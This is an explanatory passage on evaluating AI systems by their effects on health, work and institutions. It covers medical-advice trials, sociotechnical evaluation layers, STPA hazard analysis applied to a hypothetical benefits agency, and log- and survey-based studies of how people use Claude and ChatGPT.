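# Evaluating AI systems by their economic, institutional and social effects

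## What it means to evaluate an AI system by its effects

An effect evaluation measures what changes in the world because people use an AI system. It may measure changes in patients' health, the hours a clerk spends on a case, the number of people a firm hires, or the public's trust in newspapers. Most AI evaluations instead score a model's responses to a set of tasks or prompts. Effect evaluators take most of their methods from fields that have long judged interventions, such as medicine, labour economics and the study of public programmes. Their work on AI has grown with the spread of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, which people now consult about subjects as varied as tax forms and chest pain.

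### A good score and an unknown effect

In medical advice, AI systems' test scores have clearly differed from their effects. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) began with ten written scenarios in which someone falls ill at home. Three doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then gave the full text of the scenarios to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. On average, the models named at least one listed condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3%.

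Next, 1,298 people in the UK worked through the same scenarios. Some could consult one of the three models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups did not differ measurably on the course of action.

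The transcripts suggest some reasons why users did not get the full benefit of the models' knowledge. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The models also mixed correct suggestions with incorrect ones, and users were poor at telling them apart. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those the users finally listed.

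Standard tests did not predict this. The models typically passed on matching questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while the people using it scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the human participants with LLMs playing patients, the results improved and correlated only weakly with the human ones. All three models are old by now, so these figures may not apply to the chatbots of late 2026, but they show that a model can score almost perfectly on a test without benefiting the people who use it.

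MedQA is a capability test, which measures what a model or system can do on set tasks. A behaviour test examines how a model tends to act in response to a prompt or in a test scenario. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) is a behaviour test for medicine. The researchers revealed patient information bit by bit in 500 medical cases and coded what each of eleven models advised at each point. Where the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the outputs did so, even after the researchers had added a short instruction to the prompt. This result is worrying alongside Bean and colleagues' transcripts, in which users left out information the model needed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that the problem starts earlier, because benchmark cases are already clearly formulated, whereas patients bring complaints that are vague, minimised or misframed.

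A behaviour test can suggest why advice goes wrong, but it cannot show what a patient does after reading the advice. Bean and colleagues' experiment is a modest evaluation of effects. It measured a change in what people concluded, but the illnesses were invented, so nobody's health depended on the answer.

### Three layers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), sorts such studies into three layers according to what the evaluator examines.

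At the capability layer, the evaluator examines the AI system and its technical parts, such as outputs, training data and filters. This layer includes behaviour tests as well as capability tests. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator studies whether the system does its job for the people using it, whether it does so equally well for different groups, and whether people come to rely on it too much. The systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment, though the "system" can be as small as one clinic and its way of providing care.

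Each layer adds context that the previous one lacks, but evaluators can work on all three at once. The model affects society, and society also shapes the model through the opinions of the people who label its training data.

Weidinger and colleagues applied the scheme to misinformation. At the capability layer, researchers measure factuality by checking a model's statements against Wikipedia or a database of facts, or by using TruthfulQA, a benchmark for false answers that a model has picked up by imitating human writing. However, a factuality score can overstate or understate harm. A video of a cat scuba diving is false but harmless, while a genuine photograph can deceive people if it accompanies a false claim.

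At the human interaction layer, experimenters test whether people are actually deceived or persuaded. They might show participants real and synthetic items and ask which they believe, or check whether reading generated text shifts political views. Results vary with readers' prior beliefs and with how the material is presented. Labelling some items as fake is meant to help readers, but earlier research found that it can make readers more inclined to believe the unlabelled items.

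At the systemic layer, evaluators study whole populations. They ask, for example, how much people trust the media, or how much of what people see is false and synthetic. Answering these questions takes time and requires surveys or representative samples of media use. Weidinger and colleagues held that evaluators can anticipate harms of this kind but can measure them only once enough people have used the system for long enough.

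One incident they cite involves all three layers. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly dipped. An evaluator could have scored how realistic the generator's images were in advance, and an experiment could have shown how many viewers would believe this one. The market dip also depended on how newsrooms checked the picture and how traders reacted to the reports.

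Weidinger and colleagues gathered every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact. Three-quarters covered text output, four covered audio and none covered video. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a count up to December 2023, in which fewer than 6% of evaluations took account of human–AI interaction and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) reviewed the field and found much the same. It added that evaluations with human subjects or longer conversations mostly treated the user as an attacker.

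These counts describe the field as it stood about three years ago. They may have been too low even then, because the 2023 survey relied on what its compilers knew, and they might not have known of a labour economist's study. Since then, researchers have run randomised trials with thousands of patients.

### Orders of effects

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts effects by how far removed they are from the system's output. First-order effects are the outputs themselves, including whether they are accurate or toxic. Second-order effects are the longer-term impacts that may follow once an organisation deploys the system. Third-order effects are broader changes that come from AI's role in society. Suppose a hospital adopts a tool that summarises patient notes. The accuracy of the summaries is a first-order effect. If doctors stop reading the full notes, that is a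 second-order effect, and if medical schools then stop teaching students to write them, that is a third-order effect.

Schwartz and colleagues also matched kinds of evaluation to the orders each can reach and the questions each can answer:

| Kind of evaluation | Order of effects | Setting | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | First | Computer tests | How often is the system's answer the most accurate one? |
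| Testing and evaluation | First and second | Computer, laboratory, field | Do users get any value from the system's summaries? |
| Verification and validation | First and second | Computer, laboratory, field | Does the system sort items as its vendor promised? |
| Programme evaluation | Second and third | Laboratory, field | Do AI assistants make people's work better? |

Programme evaluation is the established practice of judging whether an intervention, such as a job-training scheme, achieved its purpose. If deploying an AI system is treated as an intervention of this kind, a hospital that wants to know whether an AI assistant improves its doctors' work cannot find out by running more benchmarks, however good.

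Schwartz and colleagues number the orders loosely. They list societal and economic ramifications among second-order effects in one place and reserve the third order for broad social change in another. The misunderstandings in Bean and colleagues' chats are also hard to classify, because they developed over minutes and so are neither system outputs nor long-term impacts. They fit best under the second order, where Schwartz and colleagues put shifts in user behaviour, but they are easier to place in the three layers.

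### Coal mines and a lost spacecraft

Both schemes draw on the idea of "socio-technical systems", a term Schwartz and colleagues trace to a 1951 study of British coal mining by the Tavistock Institute's Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that the mines were getting more machinery, yet productivity did not keep pace. Absenteeism averaged 20%, and men were leaving for the factories.

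Before mechanisation, small teams ran the whole cycle of digging coal on their own responsibility. The mechanised "longwall" method spread many men along one long coal face, gave each a single task and left the coordination to supervisors. According to the summary in Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, the 1951 article described how this broke up the strong bonds that the old way of working had encouraged. At the Haighmoor, a new seam in South Yorkshire, the men had gone back to self-governing groups that swapped roles and shifts, but with more mechanisation than before. Trist found low absence, few accidents and high output there, while the conventional parts of the same pit had the usual problems.

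Trist concluded that economic performance and job satisfaction depend on how well the people and the equipment fit together. The contrast is only suggestive, because the new seam differed in more than its form of work organisation. Better roof control had made a different layout possible there, and the men had proposed the arrangements themselves. Still, the argument gave later researchers a reason to study the machine alongside the three levels that Trist set out: the work group, the whole organisation and the wider society. Scholars are still extending the argument. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, describes models, people and institutions as shaping one another in loops, and includes benchmarks among the things that shape them.

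Safety engineering was a second source. Aerospace engineers pioneered "system safety" in the 1950s to cope with the complexity of military aircraft and missiles. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) uses it to argue against the common assumption that accidents will not happen as long as no part fails. Its counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and, as expected, produced spurious signals. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines. The lander crashed even though the legs and the software had both met their specifications.

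Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident. The distinction rests on the difference between reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it makes its product without fail while leaking toxins. An operator who prevents an explosion by ignoring a bad procedure is unreliable but, on that occasion, safe.

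Weidinger and colleagues took from this tradition the principle that context determines whether a capability causes harm. A benchmark score is like a reliability figure for one component of a system that also includes the people who consult the model. The analogy is imperfect because the lander's parts had written requirements. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues point out that developers often design generative AI for open-ended use, which makes it hard to define what an evaluator should measure.

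### Outcome, counterfactual and spillover

An outcome is the thing in the world whose change the evaluator measures. Choosing one is harder than it sounds. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, added an LLM tool called AI Consult to its electronic medical records. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) examined 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Those are good results, but errors matter because of their effects on patients, and the study did not settle whether making fewer errors improved patients' health.

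In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured a patient outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool. Treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with AI and 2.0% without, according to ReachMD, a difference that chance could easily explain. The University of Birmingham reported that clinical decisions did improve. Only about 200 patients can have had a treatment failure at these rates, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

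The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI system. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators have to estimate it. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, a 2026 trial, used software that flagged suspicious X-rays and, on randomly chosen days, also moved them up the queue. The other days served as the counterfactual. Across 93,326 X-rays, the median wait for a follow-up CT scan was 53 days both with and without prioritisation. If waits had averaged 60 days the year before, a hospital that had only that earlier figure for comparison might have credited the software with saving a week. Because the AI was available on every day of the trial, the result shows only the effect of reordering the queue, and the AI may still help radiologists in other ways.

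A spillover is an effect on people outside the group that got the system. Programmers have long posted questions and answers on the public website Stack Overflow. In a 2023 study that Weidinger and colleagues describe, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared activity on the site between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. If programmers take their questions to a chatbot, those who never use one find fewer new answers on the site. An evaluator who only compared chatbot users with non-users would miss that loss and, because it slows the non-users' work, would overestimate how much the chatbot helps.

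## Defining the system, the outcomes and the comparison

An evaluator has to decide what to measure, and what to compare it with, before people start using the AI system. Once every clerk in an office has worked with an assistant for a year, the evaluator can no longer measure how long the work took without it. HM Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025), the UK finance ministry's advice to government departments, therefore recommends planning the evaluation while the project is being designed. The planning has five steps: defining the system's boundary, listing the people it affects, writing down how it is supposed to work, choosing outcomes and measures, and stating the comparison.

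An invented benefits agency can serve as an example. It pays people whose illness or disability keeps them from working. Its 600 caseworkers decide 240,000 claims a year and spend about three hours on each. A caseworker reads the claimant's form and medical evidence, applies the rules and writes a letter giving the decision and the reasons. Claimants who disagree can appeal to an independent tribunal. The agency plans to give caseworkers an LLM-based assistant that reads the file and drafts the letter, including a proposed decision. The caseworker can sign the draft, change it or ignore it, and remains responsible for the decision.

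### The boundary and the people affected

The narrowest boundary includes only the model and its drafts. It lets an evaluator check the drafts against the rules, but not whether claimants get the money they are entitled to. A boundary around the agency's offices adds the caseworkers, their managers and their targets. The tribunal should also be included, because much of the extra work will fall to it if the assistant leads to worse decisions. The agency in this example draws the boundary there and excludes the company that supplies the model, because tracing effects along a supply chain takes different methods.

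*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) offers a worksheet that separates direct users, such as a loan officer, from indirect users, such as the loan applicants whom the results affect. It also has spaces for intended outcomes, positive and negative impacts, and metrics. When the researchers tried it with 17 experts from US finance, every use that came up was internal to the firm, such as drafting credit memos or supporting call-centre staff. Indirect users are worth recording even for internal uses, because a borrower may be refused a loan over a credit memo they never see.

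At the agency, the caseworkers who use the assistant are its direct users. The claimants are indirect users, and many will never know that it exists. Other indirect users include the tribunal's judges, the charities that help people appeal, and relatives who support a claimant during an appeal. Caseworkers without the assistant are also indirect users, since managers may start sending them the difficult cases. The hardest people to find are those who never apply. If word spreads that "the computer turns everyone down", some people who are entitled to the benefit may not claim it. They won't appear in the agency's records, so the evaluator would have to look for them through surveys or advice charities.

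### The theory of change

A theory of change is a written chain of steps from introducing a system to its expected outcomes, with the assumption behind each step. HM Treasury wants the chain to cover unintended effects and the strength of the evidence for each assumption. It warns that a version containing only the intended results will probably miss the harmful ones. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the government's general manual on evaluation, also suggests writing a "negative programme theory", which lists the reasons why each step might fail. The agency's version could look like this:

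| Step | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant drafts a decision for each claim | The file is complete and the rules it applies are current | A doctor's letter is missing, so the draft proposes a refusal |
| The caseworker checks the draft against the file | Caseworkers have the time and still know the rules | After a run of good drafts, caseworkers stop checking |
| Caseworkers spend the time they save on harder claims | Managers leave that time with them | Managers raise the daily target instead |
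| Claimants get correct decisions sooner | Faster drafting shortens the whole wait | Wrongful refusals rise, and claimants wait for an appeal |
| Claimants understand the reasons and appeal only when they have a case | The letter gives the real reasons for the decision | Fluent but generic reasons make appeals longer, because the tribunal has to reconstruct what happened |

One way to fill the right-hand column is to hold a "pre-mortem", a meeting in which participants assume that the project has failed and propose plausible reasons. Caseworkers should attend because they know which checks people skip in practice.

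The second row probably matters most, because the agency relies on caseworkers to catch the assistant's mistakes. Members of the public did this badly in Bean and colleagues' experiment. Trained caseworkers may do better, but the agency should measure whether they do. HM Treasury also mentions the opposite risk, that users underestimate a tool's accuracy and don't use it.

### Finding unsafe interactions with STPA

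The table shows effects in only one direction, from the assistant to the claimant. But some failures come from feedback loops, in which caseworkers, software and rules keep reacting to one another. Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such failures in advance, and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real systems.

Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps:

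1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and draw the system's boundary.
2. Model the control structure, meaning who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are actions that could lead to a loss in bad conditions.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain how those actions could come about.

VTT, a Finnish research centre, uses "hazard" to mean a state that precedes a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. The loss need not be physical. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements, gives loss of fairness and loss of reputation as examples. For the agency, the main loss is that an entitled person goes without the benefit, and one hazard is that a claim reaches the decision stage with evidence missing.

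The control structure consists of loops. In the basic loop that Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, describes, a controller acts on a process and gets feedback from it. The controller chooses each action using a "process model", a picture of what state the process is in, and accidents often happen when that picture is wrong. In one of the agency's loops, the caseworker is the controller and the claim is the process. One of the caseworker's control actions is to put a claim on hold and ask for more evidence. The feedback comes from the file, the assistant's draft and, much later, any appeal. Thomas lists four ways in which a control action can be hazardous, and each has a counterpart here:

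- **The caseworker does not take a necessary action.** A doctor's letter is missing, the draft proposes a refusal for lack of evidence, and the caseworker signs it without asking for the letter.
- **The caseworker takes an unsafe action.** The assistant's summary has left out a letter that is in the file. The caseworker asks for it again, the claimant ignores what looks like a mistake, and the rules then require a refusal.
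- **The timing is wrong.** The caseworker asks for the letter after the claimant's deadline for sending evidence has passed.
- **The action ends too soon.** The case software marks held claims as overdue after ten days, so the caseworker releases the claim before the letter arrives.

The last step is to explain how such things could happen. Suppose the caseworker signs the refusal with the letter missing, and an entitled person gets no money. As with the Mars Polar Lander, no part of the system has broken. The assistant drafted from the file as it stood, as its designers intended. The rule that a claim needs medical evidence is reasonable. The caseworker has a target to meet and has seen a hundred sound drafts in a row. A different team handles appeals, so the caseworker never hears that the tribunal overturned the decision and keeps believing the drafts are safe to sign.

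The analysis suggests two changes to the design. The software could block any refusal for lack of evidence until the agency has asked for that evidence and waited a set time, and the agency could send appeal results back to the caseworker who made the decision. The analysis also gives the evaluator a measure, the number of refusals for lack of evidence that went out with no request on file. STPA does not estimate how often these problems will happen, and its results depend on who takes part. Analysts usually consult designers, managers and operators. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which applies the method to public-sector algorithms, treats an algorithm's opacity as a hazard in itself because it affects several groups at once. That is a reason to include claimants' advisers in the agency's analysis.

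### Outcomes, measures and the trouble with "time saved"

The agency wants better service, which "time saved per decision" captures badly. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to stand for. The agency will still be tempted to make time saved its main measure, because its software already logs how long each file stays open.

Suppose the assistant cuts the average decision from three hours to two and a half. Across 240,000 claims a year, that saves 120,000 staff hours. Suppose it also leads to 4,800 more appeals, each of which takes agency staff eight hours. Those appeals take 38,400 hours, so the agency still saves 81,600 hours, and the assistant looks like a success even when rework is counted. But 4,800 more people are going through an appeal, some of them for money they should have had from the start. Including rework makes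 the estimate of staff time more accurate, but it doesn't show how well the agency serves claimants.

The measure can mislead in other ways. If most of a claimant's wait is for a doctor's report, faster drafting will hardly shorten it. If a refusal takes less time to write than an award, an assistant that refuses more people will look efficient.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a procedure for avoiding such "brittle proxies". The evaluator first asks the people involved to say in their own words what matters to them. One sample question is whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework. The evaluator then turns each concern into a construct (a clearly defined property or outcome) and links it to things people could observe. The evaluator records all this in a "context brief", along with how work flows,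 where people make decisions, how the system might influence those decisions and what nobody yet knows.

The brief's example is a hypothetical state-owned rail operator that uses AI to rank applicants for a safety-critical job. According to the brief, recruiters under time pressure may simply accept the highest-ranked applicants, and the ranking criteria may not match the skills needed to manage disruption. Its questions include how often recruiters override the ranking and whether anyone records it, neither of which a benchmark score would show.

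The agency's worry about staff who stop checking needs the same treatment. The share of drafts that caseworkers sign unchanged is an ambiguous indicator, because a high share could mean either excellent drafts or inattentive caseworkers. A better test is to give caseworkers practice files with planted errors and count how many they catch, although people who suspect a test may check more carefully than usual.

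Wrongful refusals are harder to measure, and the figures can easily mislead, as a worked example from HM Treasury shows. A department gives some grant officers an AI system that flags possible fraud. Officers with the system and officers without it assess about 20,000 applications per group, and the group with the system rejects 10% of them, compared with 5% for the other group. Rejected applicants in both groups appeal and succeed at the same rates, which HM Treasury takes as evidence that the extra rejections did not harm legitimate applicants.

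That conclusion does not follow, because the appeal rates are shares of rejected applications, and the officers with AI rejected twice as many. If 5% of rejected applicants in each group won on appeal, 50 people would have won in the group without AI and 100 in the group with it. The share of rejections that were wrong would be the same, but twice as many legitimate applicants would have been rejected.

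The agency should therefore count wrongful refusals per thousand claims, and not rely on appeals alone, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. It could have experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the draft or the original decision. This costs money and the caseworkers will sometimes disagree, but it produces results within weeks. Other sectors lack such a quick check. Choong and colleagues note that banks struggle to connect their reports of suspicious transactions to any law-enforcement outcome. The agency could also measure the days from claim to final decision, including any appeal, and the total staff hours per claim.

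### The comparison and the baseline

The agency's counterfactual is what would have happened to the same claims, in the same months, without the assistant. The evaluator needs to define "without the assistant", because some caseworkers may already be pasting text into a public chatbot, in which case ordinary practice already includes AI. If the agency also retrains the caseworkers who get the assistant, comparing them with everyone else will measure the combined effect of the assistant and the training. An evaluator who wants the effect of the assistant alone has to train both groups.

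HM Treasury asks departments to document "business as usual" precisely and collect a baseline before they introduce the AI. The baseline is a record of outcomes and the people involved. For the agency, this means several months of decision times, refusals and appeals, plus a sample of old claims that experts have decided again. The baseline shows whether the groups with and without the assistant were alike at the start and makes a later estimate more precise, but it is not a counterfactual. The evaluator can build the comparison group in several ways, and randomising who gets the assistant is usually the strongest.

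The guidance also calls for separate results for different groups of people. An assistant may work less well for some groups because of its training data, or because people with certain disabilities find it hard to use. It could also narrow gaps between groups if it is less biased than the person doing the same job. At the agency, claimants with mental illness might fare worse than those with a broken back because their evidence is less clear-cut, and an average over all claims could hide this. The evaluator has to name such groups in advance so that the sample includes enough people from each.

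The government revised the Magenta Book in May 2026, but the core of this has not changed. HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) lists AI among six areas with substantive changes, but the new material is about how evaluators can use AI themselves, for instance to screen literature or code interviews. For evaluations of AI projects, the new *Magenta Book* refers readers to the existing 2025 guidance. Its other additions still matter to the agency. It promotes "Test and Learn", in which teams try out parts of a project on a small scale and adjust them, but says this does not replace a robust evaluation of the whole. It also encourages evaluators to register their plans beforehand, which would make it harder for the agency to switch to "time saved" if the other results are disappointing.

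### CIRCLE

Writing a plan does not ensure that anyone carries it out. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-stage cycle in which each stage produces a document that the next stage uses. It illustrates the cycle with a hypothetical school that is worried about over-reliance on a chatbot.

The cycle starts with *Contextualize*, the context specification that Holmes and colleagues describe. Here evaluators turn the school's vague worry into a specific one, that teachers and students might defer to the chatbot instead of using their own judgement. In *Identify*, evaluators decide what evidence would show this and which methods could produce it, from automated tests to long-term studies. *Represent* is the trial itself. Its main addition is that evaluators recruit people who do not use AI and give their responses extra weight, so that enthusiasts do not dominate the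 results.

In *Compare*, evaluators connect what they saw to the original concern, for example by counting how often teachers review the quizzes that the chatbot writes. In *Learn*, they explain the findings to school staff in plain language, so that staff can interpret them for their own classrooms and act on them. In *Extend*, they continue monitoring at the district, school, classroom and individual levels after the decision, and what they find can lead them to redefine the concern and begin again.

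Much of this overlaps with a theory of change and ordinary good practice. CIRCLE adds a chain of documents that lets a reader trace any figure in the final report back to a concern raised at the start. It is weaker on the comparison. Schwartz and colleagues mention comparison groups as one design choice in the second stage, whereas HM Treasury treats the comparison as central, so the agency would benefit from using both. Schwartz and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach is slower and more expensive than automated testing. Because the school example is invented, it cannot show whether the extra effort leads to better decisions.

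### What to test first

An impact study costs a lot, and the agency could waste one on a bad assistant. Abrol, Chia and colleagues, in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, address this problem for people who fund and run AI projects in international development. They sort evaluations into four levels:

1. **Model:** does the AI behave as its developers want?
2. **Product:** do people use it as intended?
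3. **User:** does it change what users think, feel or do?
4. **Impact:** does it improve outcomes such as health, income or learning, at a reasonable cost?

They advise funders to ask for model results before demanding an impact study. An unreliable model is unlikely to improve anyone's life, and developers can rewrite and retest a prompt far faster than a call centre can retrain its staff. Similarly, a product that nobody uses will rarely have any later effects.

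Practitioners often work in a different order. For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed organisations that build AI tools for health, justice and public services, and found that many began with whatever worried them most. RightWalk Foundation, which was building an AI agent for a government apprenticeship portal, first wanted to know whether people would use it. Cliniva, a women's health provider, took a rough prototype to users before refining the model.

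The interviewees also found it hard to separate the product from its users. People may abandon a tool because of a confusing screen, a weak model, unclear content or mistaken expectations, and usage figures don't show which. Intelehealth, which supports telemedicine doctors, looks at how much doctors have to edit the AI's suggestions, a measure that depends on the doctors as well as the model. The interviews are good evidence of how small organisations cope with limited money, but they do not show that the results are better.

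The agency has strong reason to test the model first, because a wrongful refusal does serious harm and the test costs little. The agency can run the assistant on a thousand closed claims that experts have decided again. If the assistant drafts refusals for many people who were entitled, the agency can stop there, while a good result would justify only moving to the next step.

After that, it makes sense to study the assistant and the caseworkers together, because the harm from a bad draft depends on whether somebody catches it. A few dozen caseworkers could use the real software to work through practice files with planted errors. If they catch most of the errors, the agency can pay for a full comparison. It should collect the baseline before any pilot, because even a small one may change how caseworkers write their decisions.

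## Measuring who uses an AI system and for what

An evaluator cannot attribute a change to an AI system without knowing who used it, how much and for which tasks. Suppose a firm gives 1,000 employees an assistant, and average output rises by 2%. If everyone used it, the average gain per user was 2%. If only 100 people used it and nobody else's output changed, those 100 must have gained about 20% on average, which is large enough that the evaluator should look for other causes. Tasks matter because an assistant used only to edit emails is unlikely to have sped up work in the warehouse.

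Evidence about use comes mainly from logs and surveys. An AI company can analyse its own product logs, which record in detail what people asked for but cover only that company's customers. A survey of workers or firms can cover a whole economy, but its results depend on what respondents remember and what they count as AI.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports from the company that develops the Claude models, is one of the most detailed log studies. Anthropic (2026) explains the method at length in the January edition.

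The first step is to draw a sample. Anthropic took a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, and a million records from its API, which businesses' own software uses to send requests to Claude. All were from one week in November 2025.

The second step is to classify the transcripts. Anthropic prompts Claude to answer a fixed set of questions about each anonymised transcript, because having staff read two million of them would be slow and would expose what users wrote. The researchers then analyse the combined answers.

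Third, Claude matches each transcript to a task in O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks of around 800 occupations. The most common match on Claude.ai was modifying software to correct errors, at 6% of conversations. More than 3,000 tasks appeared, and the top ten made up 24% of conversations. A match describes the task and not the user's job, so a shopkeeper who asks for help with a broken website counts towards programmers' work.

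Finally, Claude scores each conversation for complexity, skill, purpose, autonomy and success. Two groups of requests from the January edition show how the scores can differ:

| Measure | What Claude estimates | Software development | Personal life management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Hours the task would take without AI | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Skill | Years of education needed to understand the prompt and the response | About 13.8 | 9.1 to 9.4 |
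| Purpose | Share of requests that are for work | 64% | 17% |
| Autonomy | How far the user leaves decisions to Claude, from 1 to 5 | About 3.5 | About 3.5 |
| Success | Share of tasks that Claude completed | 61% | 78% |

Anthropic tracks automation separately from autonomy. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user works through it with Claude or learns from it. For example, a request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated but leaves Claude few decisions to make.

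The success score needs the most caution because Claude grades its own work using only the transcript. A user may run Claude's code an hour later, find that it fails and never mention it in the conversation. The score also strongly affects other results. Anthropic had estimated from time savings that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. Accounting for failed tasks lowered that estimate to 1.2 points with Claude.ai data and 1.0 with API data.

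Anthropic checked the new classifiers by comparing Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts. These came from users who had sent feedback and so had allowed staff to read them. For the API, Anthropic used internal and synthetic data. It describes the nine classifiers it kept as "directionally accurate", which means they can distinguish harder tasks from easier ones even if the exact figures are off.

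Changing the model that classifies conversations can also change the results. Between August and November 2025, the share of Claude.ai conversations in which users simply told Claude to do something fell from 39% to 32%. Over the same period, Anthropic switched its classifier from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says such switches tend to have modest effects, but the published shares don't show how much of the fall came from changes in how people used Claude. Running both models on the same sample of conversations would show how much came from the switch.

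### Continuous sampling and a survey

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with a small sample taken every day. Use varies with the calendar. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A one-week sample from mid-April would have overstated how often people usually ask Claude about taxes.

The June edition also links people's survey answers to their use of Claude. Anthropic launched the survey in April and randomly sampled up to 20 sessions per person from between mid-May and early June. It excluded people with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700. Of these, 86% said that AI had made them faster and 69% said that it had improved the quality of their work. People who handed over whole tasks more often were also more optimistic about their future pay and job prospects. Anthropic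 could not rule out that enthusiasm for AI explains both the delegation and the optimism.

The respondents differ greatly from the US workforce. About 30% had computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% were women. Some respondents live outside the United States, so the comparison is rough, but geography doesn't explain gaps this large. Management tasks accounted for just 4% of sessions even though 23% of respondents were managers, so the tasks people use AI for are a poor guide to their jobs.

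An analyst could correct the mix of jobs by giving more weight to occupations with too few respondents, but a builder who opens Claude five times in a few weeks is probably unlike most builders. Comparing such people with non-users would risk selection bias, the error that arises when users already differ from non-users. If keen, well-organised workers take up Claude first, their good results will make it look more useful than it is.

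The June edition seems to be the latest. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic still listed the index as last updated on 26 June, although it has since published separate studies of particular groups.

### One provider's users

A log study describes one company's customers, who can differ greatly from those of other companies. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by economists at OpenAI and David Deming of Harvard, also used a model to classify messages. OpenAI says the sample was 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer plans. According to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, no one on the research team saw users' messages.

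National Review reported that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming, while writing made up 40% of work-related messages. On Claude.ai, by contrast, computing and mathematical tasks accounted for about a third of conversations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says 70% of ChatGPT Use is Non-Work Related* reports that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%, whereas Anthropic classed 46% of Claude.ai conversations as work.

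These figures are not strictly comparable. One study counted messages and the other conversations, "computing and mathematical" is broader than programming, and programmers may use OpenAI's models through products the study left out. Even so, an eightfold gap in coding probably reflects a real difference between the two sets of users.

Differences remain even within a single occupation. Three AI companies published studies of scientists between September and November 2026:

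- Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages.
- Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).
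- Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini with a survey of over 600 scientists. They found that scientists use general-purpose models for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts.

Read alone, the first study could suggest that scientists mostly want help with papers, and the second that they mostly want help with data. Each company drew up its own categories, which may explain part of the difference. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese news report on the OpenAI study, also relays the criticisms that the study's participants were already interested in AI and that nobody could check the labels by hand, because the team relied on automatic classification to protect privacy.

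Outside researchers can do little to resolve such disagreements, because a few companies hold most of the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies, and Anthropic collected the data and gave them only aggregates. Anyone can study public collections of chats, but these lean towards casual use.

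### Three measures of exposure

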